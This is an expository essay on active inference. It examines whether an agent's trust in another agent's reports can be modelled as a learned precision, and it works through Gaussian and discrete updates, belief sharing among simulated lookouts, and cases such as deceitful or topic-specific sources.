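# Trust as learned precision: how active-inference agents weigh each other's reports

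## Active inference and precision: the background

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that grew out of theoretical neurobiology, largely through the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It treats all three as ways for an agent to keep its probabilistic model of its surroundings in good agreement with what it observes. Researchers have used the theory to simulate brains and psychiatric symptoms, and some of them now propose it as a basis for artificial agents that tell each other what they believe. Such an agent has to decide how much each report should count. The theory already has a number for this, precision, which sets how far a piece of evidence moves a belief. Some writers also use precision to explain trust. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a person's trust in a machine as a high precision on beliefs about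 how the machine will behave.

### The generative model and free energy

In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution, such as one over the possible locations of an object. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents that search a network of connected locations for a rewarding object. The object's location is a hidden state, which the agent has to infer because it cannot observe it directly. The agent receives an observation, either "visible" or "not visible", that can be wrong. When it stands where the object is, it sees the object with probability 0.8, and when it stands anywhere else, it still seems to see the object with probability 0.2.

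The agent's generative model consists of a prior belief about the hidden states, a likelihood (how probable each observation is under each state), and a rule for how states change over time. In the search task, the object stays put and the agent's position changes with its moves. If we ignore time and write $s$ for the hidden state and $o$ for the observation, the model is the joint distribution $P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$. In perception, the agent inverts this model to infer which hidden state probably caused an observation.

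Bayes' rule does the job exactly, but it requires a sum over every possible state, and in realistic models that sum is too large to compute. Active-inference agents therefore hold an approximate belief $Q(s)$ and adjust it until a quantity called variational free energy is as low as they can get it:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

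$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The complexity term therefore raises $F$ as the new belief moves away from the prior. The accuracy term is the average log-probability of the observation under the new belief, so a belief that explains the observation well lowers $F$.

Suppose the searching agent starts with a belief of 0.30 that the object is at its own location, and then sees it. If it ignores the observation and stays at 0.30, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and $F$ is 1.19. If it becomes certain, accuracy is as good as it can be, but complexity is high and $F$ rises to 1.43. The minimum, 0.97, lies at a belief of 0.63, which is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. The two agree because free energy also equals the surprise of the observation (the negative logarithm of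 its probability under the model) plus the divergence between $Q$ and the true posterior. Changing the belief does not affect the surprise, so the agent can lower $F$ only by bringing $Q$ closer to the true posterior.

"Correct" here means correct under the agent's own model. If the 0.8 and the 0.2 are wrong, the agent will still minimise free energy but arrive at the wrong belief. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about action in *Active Inference*. When such an agent behaves oddly, they attribute it to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or bad model assumptions, because the decision rule is always the same. For an agent that listens to others, those assumptions include how reliable each of the others is.

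To choose between plans, an agent uses a forward-looking version of free energy, called expected free energy, and favours the plan with the lowest value. A plan's value is low when the agent expects the plan to yield information about hidden states (information gain) and lead to observations the agent prefers. The model represents these preferences as prior probabilities over outcomes, where reinforcement learning would use a reward. A separate parameter, policy precision, controls how strongly the agent favours the best-scoring plan. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) let policy precision vary between partners in a simulated investment game. It affects how firmly the agent acts on its beliefs about a partner but doesn't change those beliefs. The precision that matters for reports acts earlier, on the beliefs themselves.

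### Precision as a weight

For a quantity that varies continuously, precision is the inverse of variance, so a measurement with variance 4 has precision 0.25. In *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, Bogacz (2017) derives the role of precision in combining evidence, using the example of an animal that guesses the size of a food item from the light it reflects. The same derivation applies to an agent that hears a report.

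Let $x$ be the unknown quantity, say a distance in metres. The agent's prior belief about $x$ is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and precision $\pi_0$. It receives a report $r$, and its model treats the report as $x$ plus normally distributed noise with precision $\pi_r$. The logarithm of prior times likelihood is then, apart from terms that do not contain $x$,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_0 (x-\mu)^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_r (r-x)^2 .$$

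The best estimate is the $x$ at which this expression peaks. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\pi_0(\mu - x) + \pi_r(r - x) = 0$, a tug-of-war in which the prior pulls one way, the report pulls the other, and each pulls in proportion to its precision. Solving for $x$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\pi_0\,\mu + \pi_r\,r}{\pi_0 + \pi_r} \;=\; \mu + \frac{\pi_r}{\pi_0+\pi_r}\,(r-\mu)$$

In the right-hand form, $r - \mu$ is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent heard and what it expected to hear. The fraction in front is the share of that difference that the agent adds to its estimate.

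Suppose the receiver believes the distance is 10 metres, with precision 0.25, and another agent reports 14 metres. The prediction error is 4 metres. If the receiver considers the channel reliable and gives the report a precision of 1, its belief moves by 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the error, to 13.2 metres. If it considers the channel unreliable and gives the same report a precision of 0.05, its belief moves by 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, of the error, to about 10.7 metres.

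This arithmetic causes two problems when the evidence comes from other agents. The first is that the belief's precision after the update, $\pi_0 + \pi_r$ (here 1.25), doesn't depend on the report's content. A report of 140 metres would move the belief to 114 but leave the agent as confident as the report of 14 did. If the report's precision is fixed, even a wild report doesn't reduce the agent's trust in its source. To adjust that trust, the agent has to treat the precision as uncertain and learn it from experience.

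The other feature is that only the ratio of the two precisions determines where the estimate lands. If the report's precision stays at 0.05 and the agent's confidence in its own prior falls from 0.25 to 0.0125, the belief again moves to 13.2. So an observer who sees only the shift in the agent's best guess cannot tell whether the agent strongly trusts the source or strongly doubts its own prior. The precision of the resulting belief does differ, at 0.0625 when the agent doubts its prior and 1.25 when it trusts the source. Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018) describe the same ambiguity in psychiatric modelling. In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, they note that an overconfident prior and an underweighted sense of hearing both give the prior more influence. Their simulated subject "heard" a voice in silence when it expected one and its auditory evidence was imprecise.

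### The discrete case

Many hidden states are categories, such as which of nine locations holds the object, and a category has no variance to invert. For these states, the counterpart of precision is in the likelihood, a matrix with one column for each state and one row for each observation. Each column contains the probabilities of the observations given that state, so it sums to 1. An observation is more informative about the state when the columns differ more sharply.

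Modellers adjust this sharpness with an exponent. They raise every entry of the matrix $A$ to a power $\zeta$ and rescale each column so that it sums to 1 again:

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}^{\,\zeta}}{\sum_k A_{kj}^{\,\zeta}}$$

An exponent above 1 sharpens the matrix, and one between 0 and 1 flattens it. At 0, all observations are equally probable in every state. The results below are for the searching agent, which began with a belief of 0.30 that the object was there and then saw it.

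| Exponent $\zeta$ | Probability of "visible" if the object is there | Odds that the sighting contributes | Belief after the sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 0.87 |

The third column shows why it makes sense to call the exponent a precision. Evidence multiplies the odds, and in this symmetric matrix the exponent changes the multiplier from 4 to $4^{\zeta}$, so the sighting counts $\zeta$ times on a logarithmic scale. Similarly, in the Gaussian case, precision multiplies the squared error in the log-likelihood. Both kinds of model also link precision to attention. *Contextual perception under active inference* (Mirza, Cullen and colleagues, 2021) describes attending as inferring the precision of a sensory signal, so that selective attention gives more weight to the relevant channel and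 less to the others.

The exponent is a convention, and there are alternatives. *ICU Delirium as a Failure of Predictive Synchronization* (2026), a two-agent model of a patient and a hospital room, instead mixes each column with a flat one, giving the informative part a weight between 0.10 and 1.00 depending on the patient's state of mind. At the lowest weight, an entry of 0.8 would become 0.53. Such a mixture can only flatten the original matrix, whereas an exponent can also sharpen it. However, no positive exponent can soften a matrix in which a source never errs, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Benrimoh and colleagues start from such an error-free matrix and add a tiny constant to every cell. Their stated reason is numerical, but without the constant their exponent would have no effect.

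### Another agent as one more observation

An active-inference agent can treat another agent's messages as observations, just as it does sensory input. The modeller adds messages to the listener's model as another kind of observation, with their own likelihood matrix from hidden states to messages. If messages and sightings are independent given the hidden state, their likelihoods multiply.

If the searching agent starts again at 0.30 but looks and does not see the object, its belief falls to 0.10. Another agent then calls out that the object is there. If the listener gives the call the same 0.8 and 0.2 as its own eyesight, the two pieces of evidence cancel and its belief returns to 0.30. With an exponent of 2 on the message channel, its belief rises to 0.63, so it now leans towards believing the other agent over its own eyes. With an exponent of 0, the call changes nothing. In *Federated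 inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) turn communication off in this way, setting the precision of the hearing channel to zero to compare three simulated lookouts with and without communication.

A message differs from a sighting in its cause, although the arithmetic treats the two alike. A sighting depends on the object's location, but a message depends on the sender's belief about that location, which can be mistaken, out of date or borrowed from someone else. If the sender is dishonest, the message may not even reflect that belief. The message matrix has to account for all of this, and the receiver has to get that matrix from somewhere.

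### Why networks of agents need the weight

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) proposes the larger goal behind this work, networks of people and machines that pool their beliefs. It illustrates the benefit with an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling around will find a tail, then some legs, and eventually a trunk. Six people who call out what they touch will identify the elephant much sooner. The proposal requires every message to carry a measure of its sender's uncertainty, so that a hesitant report counts for less than a confident one.

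This is sensible as far as it goes, but the measure is the sender's own. A receiver that takes it at face value will give the most weight to whoever sounds most certain, including a source that is certain and wrong. Çatal and colleagues produced a version of this failure without any liar in the room. Four agents began with the same strong and mistaken belief about where the object was and kept broadcasting their beliefs to one another, each taking the others' beliefs straight into its own. All of them eventually visited the spot and found nothing, and still they could not give the belief up, because the incoming messages outweighed what they saw. A weight on the receiver's side would at least have given their eyes a chance. (The authors' own remedy was to change what the agents send.)

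The white paper on ecosystems considers the question of which messages an agent should listen to solved in principle for the simple case, where the agent chooses the messages with the greatest expected information gain. I doubt that this removes the need for a well-founded weight, because an agent computes expected information gain from its own likelihood matrix and so will expect to learn most from the sources it already considers precise. Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* that the expected value of a source can be arbitrarily far from its real value, and they build a model of social media on that gap. Their agents assume from the start that like-minded neighbours provide more reliable information, and so prefer to read them. The paper uses this assumption to explain how echo chambers form among agents that only seek what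 they expect to be informative.

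## What it means to identify trust with a precision

On the precision account, agent A's trust in agent B is the precision of the likelihood $P_A(r_B \mid s)$ in A's generative model, where $s$ is a hidden state of the world and $r_B$ is a report from B. This likelihood gives the probability of each report B might send under each state. In the Gaussian case, its precision is the inverse variance $\pi_{AB}$ that A attributes to the noise in B's reports. In the discrete case, it is the exponent $\zeta_{AB}$ on the likelihood matrix for B's reports. The order of the subscripts matters because A can give B's reports a precision of 4 while B gives A's reports a precision of 0.1. Trust is also specific to what the reports are about, so the precision A gives B's reports of an object's location implies nothing about B's reports on other matters.

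The definition covers only listening. When Friston and colleagues set the precision of the hearing channel to zero, their simulated lookouts could neither recognise calls nor produce them. But an agent that distrusts B can still speak clearly to B, so a model of trust has to treat speaking and hearing separately.

The definition also assumes that B's report doesn't specify its own weight, but some reports do. If B reports that its evidence favours the left-hand box by 4 to 1, and A believes B's odds are calibrated, meaning that they match how often B is right, then A should multiply its own odds by 4, however poor it considers B's eyesight. A short-sighted source will rarely have evidence that strong, but when it does, its odds should count as much as anyone else's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes this point about a worker who receives probability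 reports from an AI tool. The precision she attributes to the tool affects which reports she expects, but not the weight of the report she receives. The paper therefore models trust as a separate behavioural weight on the logarithm of the odds. With a weight of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 count as 2 to 1.

This is the same arithmetic as the exponent in the discrete case, so we can still identify trust with a precision, but what the precision describes depends on what B sends. It is a belief about how noisy B's readings are if B sends raw readings, and about how far B overstates its evidence if B sends probabilities. A receiver who thinks B's evidence supports odds of only 2 to 1 when B reports 4 to 1 is still doing ordinary Bayesian inference.

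### Which precision?

Writers on active inference disagree about which part of the model represents trust. Schoeller and colleagues define it as the precision of action plans that involve another agent. Their leading candidate for the source of this precision is the agent's transition beliefs, which specify what will happen next if either party acts in a certain way. A person who trusts a robot has precise beliefs about how it will respond to her, so she can plan many steps ahead before the outcomes become too uncertain. Without that trust, she can plan only a step or two, remains unsure which plan is best and falls back on habits that leave the robot out. They also consider the alternatives that she finds the robot's behaviour ambiguous (an imprecise likelihood) or has vague prior beliefs about which plans to consider. They call it "an open question" which of these precisions people experience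 as trust.

Even their likelihood candidate differs from channel precision, because it links the robot's state to the robot's behaviour, whereas channel precision links a state of the world to B's report about it. The concept in their paper closest to channel precision is epistemic trust, a term from psychiatry for the confidence a person places in someone as a source of knowledge. *The power of the group*, an article on group psychotherapy, cites Krupnik's more demanding reading of the term, in which a trusting person adopts the other's whole generative model as reliable. This involves much more than giving a report some weight, since the person also accepts how the other would interpret evidence that neither has seen yet.

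Some models represent trust differently. In Shah and Pashea's model, the partner-specific number is a policy precision. *Chaotic Itinerancy in Collective Behaviour Emerging from Active Inference* (Miyano and Shiono, 2026) simulates theatre workshops and represents trust as a hidden state and as a network tie that changes with how closely two agents' actions match. Trust then controls whether a surprising experience makes a lasting change to an agent's preferences.

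*Trust as Predictive Precision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the closest match to channel precision. Its agents exchange noisy messages generated from their internal representations of the world. Each agent learns a directed precision for every source by minimising expected log loss (the average negative log-probability it gave to what it then received). Trust is the calibrated precision of a source's messages after the agent has accounted for the mismatch between its own representation and the source's, and for the noise that no learning can remove. According to the abstract, the optimal precision has a closed form, called a trust kernel.

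A simple Gaussian calculation, which need not coincide with that kernel, shows how mismatch and noise can combine. Let $e$ be the difference between B's report and what A's model predicted. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss is

$$L(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi\,\mathbb{E}[e^2] - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \pi .$$

The first term penalises A for assigning a high precision to reports that miss the prediction, and the second penalises it for a needlessly low one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi^* = 1/\mathbb{E}[e^2]$. If the error consists of a constant mismatch $m$ and independent noise with variance $v$, then

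$$\pi^* = \frac{1}{m^2 + v}.$$

Suppose B's distance readings have a variance of 1, but B measures from the gate while A measures from a door 2 metres away. The best precision for A to assign to B's reports falls from 1 to 0.2, although B's instrument is as good as before. Agents with similar representations have a small $m$, so they will trust each other more even if they have no preference for similar agents. The paper also derives an influence that resembles such a preference, with the restriction that agreement supports trust only through calibrated predictive reliability.

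For reports, channel precision is the best of these candidates because it enters the belief update at the point where the report arrives. Whether it is also what people mean by trust is an empirical question. Schoeller and colleagues propose fitting models to people's choices, estimating each precision separately and checking which one correlates with established measures of trust. *Updating beliefs about pain following advice* shows why this is difficult. The study had too few trials per person to estimate precisions from the belief changes themselves, so the researchers used measures of participants' social and sensory uncertainty as stand-ins and added a free scale factor to make the two comparable. A good fit under those conditions could show that such ratings are associated with belief change, but not that they measure a precision.

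Other designs combine trust with the sender's stated confidence. *Subjective-Graph LLM Agents for Simulating Uncertainty in Classroom Social Perception* (2026) gives a message the precision

$$\tau = \max\{0.01,\; \omega\,(1-u)/0.3^2\},$$

where $\omega$ is the receiver's trust in the sender, between 0 and 1, and $u$ is the uncertainty the sender admits to. A trusted but hesitant classmate ($\omega = 0.9$, $u = 0.7$) and a distrusted but confident one ($\omega = 0.3$, $u = 0.1$) both get a precision of 3. Here trust is one factor in the precision. In *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026), a design for agents on future mobile networks, the weight depends on a ratio. The sender's asserted precision stands above the line, and below it stands the divergence between its message and what its public profile would lead the receiver to expect. A sender can therefore make up for a doubled divergence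 by claiming to be twice as precise. That is a good reason to reserve the word "trust" for a number that the receiver sets and the sender cannot simply assert.

### Belief, trustworthiness and reliance

Trusting a source is different from believing what it reports. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) distinguishes how seriously a learner takes a piece of information from how probable the learner thinks it is. In its simplest example, a learner with belief $P$ observes an event $\phi$ with confidence $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and updates to the mixture $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha\,P(\cdot \mid \phi)$. The learner ignores the observation when $\alpha = 0$ and accepts it completely when $\alpha = 1$.

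Suppose a stranger, whom A trusts at 0.1, says that the shop closes at six, and A's probability for this rises from 0.90 to 0.91. Then a colleague, whom A trusts at 0.8, reports a fire in the building, and A's probability of a fire rises from 0.01 to 0.80. A trusts the colleague far more but is more certain of what the stranger said, so measuring A's trust by its agreement with each statement would rank the two speakers in the wrong order.

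Richardson distinguishes both quantities from the statistical reliability of a source, and shows how they relate using the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter has a sensor precision and a gain, which is the share of the prediction error used to correct the estimate. As in the Gaussian update, the gain also rises when the receiver is less certain of its prior. A traveller lost in a strange town will follow almost anyone's directions, but it would be odd to conclude that she trusts everyone there. Richardson offers the gain as an example of his learner's confidence, but the traveller's case is a reason to identify trust with the precision instead.

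Richardson's notion of confidence is also broader than precision in one respect. Suppose a company trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions to screen applicants, and wants to discriminate less than it did before. It should place little confidence in the old decisions, even if the records are perfectly accurate, because it does not want to learn from them. A belief about noise can't express that reason. Richardson treats confidence based only on a probabilistic model of the observations as a special case that includes channel precision.

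Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a fact about the source. Schoeller and colleagues reproduce a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that plots a person's trust in a machine against how trustworthy the machine is. When the two match, trust or distrust is justified. Trust in an untrustworthy machine leads to misuse, and distrust of a trustworthy one leads to disuse. In the discrete model, we compare A's matrix for B with how often B actually sends each message in each state. *Trust as Predictive Precision* blurs the difference between trust and trustworthiness by defining trust as a *calibrated* precision. Taken literally, this definition rules out misplaced trust, which a designer needs to be able to describe. It is cleaner to call the precision that A assigns "trust" and treat calibration as the standard it should meet.

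Reliance is action, and it depends on the stakes. After B's reports, A may be 90 percent sure that a shop is open and 90 percent sure that a mushroom is edible. A will probably walk to the shop but not eat the mushroom, although B's reports had the same precision in both cases. People can also keep relying on something after they have stopped actively judging whether to trust it. Schoeller and colleagues describe people who no longer remember phone numbers, only where to look them up, and they suggest boredom as a marker of overreliance. So nobody can infer the channel precision from A's behaviour without knowing A's prior beliefs, its preferences and how firmly it commits to its plans.

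### Hard cases

If trust were precision about how a partner will respond, A would highly trust a partner in an investment game who keeps the money every time. Schoeller and colleagues avoid that result by requiring the predictable behaviour to be beneficial, but benefit is not a precision. Channel precision measures how much the partner's announcements reveal about what it will do. If the partner promises to cooperate whatever it intends, the columns of its message matrix are identical and A should give the promise no weight. A can completely trust the word of a partner that openly announces it will keep the money, and still refuse to invest. A single number can represent trust here, as long as it refers to the reports and A represents the partner's conduct in another part of its model.

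An honest source with poor sensors is an easier case. Its reports are noisy, so A gives them a low precision. That weight is right whatever causes the noise, though calling it "distrust" sounds harsh because the source has done nothing wrong.

A single number for trust fails when a source is always wrong. If there are only two boxes and B always names the empty one, B's reports identify the full box perfectly. A complete message matrix can record this, because its columns differ as much as possible. But if A starts from a matrix in which B is right with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2, an exponent that cannot go below zero can at best flatten the matrix until B's reports have no effect. An exponent of −1 would swap the two entries and turn each report into evidence for the other box. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes such a sign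 in its learning rule. The change in the receiver's opinion contains the factor $1 - 2\Phi(h_\mu)$, where $h_\mu$ reflects its trust in the sender and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor is zero at neutral trust and has opposite signs on either side, so a distrusted sender moves the receiver's opinion in the opposite direction from a trusted one.

A negative sign is less informative when there are more options. With nine equally likely locations, a report from a source that is always wrong eliminates one location and raises the probability of each of the others from 0.111 to 0.125. A negative sign also does not imply malice, since an honest source with crossed wires would receive one too.

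If B is an expert on only one subject, A needs a separate precision for each topic. Suppose B answers two-option questions correctly 95 percent of the time in medicine and 50 percent of the time in finance. If A has checked equal numbers of both and pools them, it estimates B's accuracy at 72.5 percent and treats every report as odds of about 2.6 to 1. A should instead treat the medical reports as odds of 19 to 1 and ignore the financial ones, which are no better than chance.

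Pooling across topics can also have social effects. *Epistemic Factionalization* (2020) simulates agents who form beliefs about several topics and trust each other's evidence according to how far they agree across all of them. The agents split into factions whose members share beliefs about unrelated topics. The simulation is only indirect evidence against a pooled precision, because its agents pool agreement, whereas an agent learning precision would pool accuracy. It does show how disagreement about one topic can lead agents to distrust good evidence about another. But separate precisions leave less data for each estimate, since ten checked reports spread over five topics provide only two per topic.

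Even within one topic, a source's accuracy can be a poor guide to how informative its reports are. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment with four advisers, two who were right 80 percent of the time and two who were right 60 percent. In each of these pairs, one adviser was always right when confident, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. By the study's measure of information gain, the most informative adviser was the one who was right 60 percent of the time overall but always right when confident. The table reconstructs the effect for two equally likely answers, assuming every adviser is confident half the time.

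| Adviser | Right when confident | Right when unsure | Information per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, informative confidence | 100% | 60% | 0.51 |
| 60% accurate, informative confidence | 100% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 80% accurate, uninformative confidence | 80% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% accurate, uninformative confidence | 60% | 60% | 0.03 |

The adviser in the second row is wrong four times in five when it is unsure, so a receiver should accept its confident answers and reverse its hesitant ones. No single precision, signed or not, lets the receiver do both. It needs a matrix that represents "left, confident" and "left, unsure" as different messages. In this framework, trust in its general form is therefore the whole mapping from states to reports, and a single precision summarizes that mapping conveniently when the source errs in a simple way.

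### Vulnerability and goodwill

Many accounts of trust are incompatible with even the full mapping because it leaves out what makes trust risky. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) cites researchers who hold that trust, unlike confidence, requires vulnerability, so someone with nothing to lose may be confident but does not trust. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023) gives the example of a person who expects the ferry to be on time because it was on time yesterday, and who does not mind either way. A precision also requires no stake in the outcome, since A can assign one to B's reports about ferries without ever intending to travel.

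The framework does represent vulnerability, in the preferences an agent uses to evaluate its plans. The advantage of keeping it there is that the stakes do not influence A's estimates. An object's distance does not depend on how much an error would hurt, so A's estimate of it should not either. The stakes should affect whether A acts on the estimate or looks for more evidence first.

*Toward A Multiscale Account of Trust* defines trust as a wager, which raises a deeper difficulty. An agent copes with the uncertainty of dealing with others by assuming that this uncertainty is low, betting that they are predictable, benevolent and compatible with the agent. It risks betrayal, which the paper describes as an extremely demanding revision of belief. Such a wager goes beyond the evidence that a calibrated precision is supposed to follow. A modeller can represent the generosity of the assumption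 as a high starting precision for strangers, but this leaves out the expectation of goodwill.

The reply is that goodwill can be one of A's beliefs. Let $m$ now stand for B's motive, which A cannot observe. A's model then contains the probability of a report given both the state and the motive, and the channel that A uses is an average over motives:

$$P_A(r_B \mid s) = \sum_m P_A(m)\,P_A(r_B \mid s, m).$$

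Suppose there are two boxes, and B would name the right one with probability 0.9 if helpful and 0.1 if deceitful. If A thinks B is helpful with probability 0.8, it expects a correct report with probability 0.74. If A thinks the two motives are equally likely, that probability is 0.5 and the report carries no weight, however well B can see. The precision A assigns to the report therefore depends partly on how likely A thinks B is to be helpful.

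Schoeller and colleagues attempt something similar when they divide trust into ability and benevolence, and place benevolence among the other agent's high-level goals. But they also equate greater benevolence with greater convergence between the two parties' models of behaviour. Convergence is weak evidence of goodwill, since a con artist also depends on understanding the victim well. A model of goodwill has to include what B wants A to believe.

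Someone who sees trust as a relationship between people, with obligations on both sides, may still object that a belief about motives is only a prediction. This objection is right about the ordinary meaning of "trust", and it limits the identification to epistemic trust. The averaged precision also has a more practical weakness. An honest source that is right 74 percent of the time because of poor sensors deserves the same weight today as B, the possibly deceitful source in the example. But if B later gains a reason to mislead A, its accuracy can drop to 10 percent, while the honest source will keep erring at the same rate.

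## How one agent's belief becomes another agent's evidence

A's message matrix for B describes how B's reports depend on the state of the world, but it doesn't specify what B puts into a report. Friston and colleagues propose a scheme for their simulated lookouts in which B sends its whole current belief. This is posterior sharing, so the message contains B's prior as well as whatever B has just observed.

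### Belief updating and belief sharing

Suppose several agents have the same hidden state in their models, such as the location of a predator. Agent $m$ has a log prior $p_m$ over that state, which comes from its beliefs about earlier and later moments, and a log likelihood $\ell_m$ from its own latest observation. In ordinary belief updating, agent $n$ can use what everyone has observed, but it keeps its own prior:

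$$q_n = \sigma\Big(p_n + \sum_m \ell_m\Big)$$

In belief sharing, it takes on everyone's priors too:

$$q_n = \sigma\Big(\sum_m (p_m + \ell_m)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ exponentiates each entry and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Adding logarithms inside it therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities.

Suppose the predator is on either the left or the right. Agent 1 has not looked but has a prior of 0.9 for the left. Agent 2 has an even prior and an observation that favours the right by 4 to 1. If they pool only their observations, agent 1 ends at 0.69 for the left and agent 2 at 0.20. If they share beliefs, both end at 0.69, so agent 1's prior has led agent 2 to favour the left despite its own observation. Agent 2 is right to adopt that prior if it came from earlier sightings, but if it was a hunch, agent 2 has let it outweigh good evidence.

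Friston and colleagues liken the outcome to a "hive mind" and show that the shared belief minimises the free energy of the whole group. This result concerns consensus under the group's models, so it doesn't guarantee that the consensus is true. Also, when the agents start from a common prior, multiplying their posteriors wrongly counts that prior once per agent. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, remove this error by having each robot send only its new evidence.

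### Why the message has to be an observation

In the belief-sharing equation, one agent's log probabilities enter another agent's belief directly. Friston and colleagues point out that the two would then no longer be individual agents. In active inference, an agent is separated from everything else by its Markov blanket, the set of variables between its internal states and the outside. Given the state of the blanket, the internal states carry no further information about the outside. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) describes the blanket as the conditional independencies that distinguish the observer from the observed. In the standard case, it consists of the agent's sense data and actions. If B's log probabilities fed straight into A's inference, no such boundary would separate A from B, and they would be a single larger reasoner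 with both agents' senses.

So B has to act by calling out, and A has to hear the call and infer what it means. This indirect communication allows for trust because A can adjust the precision of its mapping from states to calls, which it couldn't do if the agents exchanged log probabilities directly.

Let $r_j$ be the probability that an incoming report gives to option $j$, and let $A_{js}$ be the probability, in the receiver's model, of hearing $j$ when the state is $s$. The report then adds the following amount to the log probability of state $s$, before rescaling:

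$$\ln \sum_j r_j A_{js}$$

For $A$, Friston and colleagues use the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so that the word for location 3 means location 3 and can never mean anything else. The sum then reduces to $\ln r_s$, the log probability in the report itself, and the belief-sharing equation comes back unchanged. Having put an observation between the two agents, the scheme makes that observation perfectly transparent. (Any one-to-one relabelling of the words would do as well, provided everyone used the same one.)

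The lookouts have one auditory channel for each kind of belief they share, and on it each agent hears the combined beliefs of all the others. Her own belief is left out so that she does not count it twice. Because the others' beliefs are combined, a precision on this channel can only raise or lower the weight she gives to all of them together.

In the social-media model in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, each receiver instead has a separate channel for each neighbour, reads one neighbour at a time, and sees only which of two hashtags that neighbour posted. The receiver has to infer the belief behind the hashtag, and the neighbour cannot attach a confidence to it. This design loses information when the neighbour is honest, but it lets the receiver represent each neighbour's reliability separately.

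### Three sentinels

In the simulation, three lookouts sit back to back while a visitor, who may be a friend or a predator, stands still or walks around them. The visitor is at one of nine locations and one of two distances. Each lookout sees about a third of the horizon and can turn her gaze left or right to see more. The lookouts can't see motion, so they infer it from successive positions, and they can tell a friend from a predator only at the closer distance. They broadcast their beliefs about the visitor's location, distance and friendliness, but not about where they are looking. Because they all call out as the next observation arrives, each call is a prediction from the previous step, and its accuracy depends on the caller's guess about how the visitor is moving.

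The visitor starts at the first location and walks clockwise for eight time steps, or about two simulated seconds. The first lookout sees the visitor immediately and broadcasts a precise belief. The other two commit to it, although they do not see the visitor until the third and fifth steps. When Friston and colleagues ran the same sequence with the auditory precision set to zero, the third lookout had no precise belief until she saw the visitor at the fifth step. Free energy was mostly lower with communication, and the third lookout benefited most. However, the first lookout's free energy was slightly higher at the third step, apparently because the others' calls distracted her.

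The third lookout's whole advantage comes from believing the others before she can check their reports. This helped her because the first lookout was right. If the first lookout had been confident but wrong, the third would have had almost no evidence of her own to weigh against that report until the fifth step.

The experiment also compares only full trust with no trust, and applies each setting to all agents at once. An identity matrix leaves little alternative, because any exponent above zero leaves it unchanged. The simulation therefore shows that listening can help, but not how an agent should choose a weight between the extremes.

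### Learning what the calls mean

The lookouts in that simulation have the identity mapping from the start, but Friston and colleagues also show that an agent can learn it. They give the first lookout a child, who sees and hears the same things as her parent but starts with a flat auditory mapping, so she can neither understand the calls nor contribute to them. She infers the state from what she sees and counts which calls go with which states. After 32 episodes of 16 time steps each, her mapping is almost the same as her parent's. Her progress is uneven because in some episodes the visitor never comes close enough for anyone to tell friend from foe, so she learns nothing about the words for them.

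The child then replaces her parent, and the next lookout gets a child. Once children have replaced all the original lookouts, the language is still nearly intact, though the words for distance and friendliness are slightly blurred. In another run, three agents with no language develop a shared one within 512 episodes, with most of it in place by about episode 128. Their language has different words from the original and uses a single word for two of the locations, so the original lookouts could not have talked to them.

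The child's learning is a case of learned precision. Her columns sharpen as she finds that the calls match what she sees, and if the callers had often been wrong, her counts would have recorded a less precise relation. But she learns one mapping for all the callers, so a single unreliable caller would make her less certain what anyone's call means.

Her learning rule also favours finding meaning in calls, because the agents are more likely to accept an update to the mapping when it makes the mapping more informative. Friston and colleagues justify this by noting that committing to a precise language can help create one. That makes sense for speakers who are building a language together, but the same rule would bias a listener towards trust when it has to find out whether a stranger is reliable.

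### Stated confidence is not channel precision

Each "word" in these simulations contains a full probability distribution, so it conveys both what the sender believes and how sure the sender is. An uncertain lookout sends a nearly flat distribution, which adds about the same amount to every option and so barely changes the receiver's beliefs. Friston and colleagues compare sending an uncertain belief to speaking quietly, and sending a precise one to speaking loudly and clearly.

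With two options, a report contributes its log-odds. A reported probability of 0.5 contributes nothing, 0.8 contributes 1.39, 0.99 contributes 4.60 and 0.999 contributes 6.91, with no upper limit. If a sender gives an option a probability of exactly zero, every listener rules it out, whatever the others have seen, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

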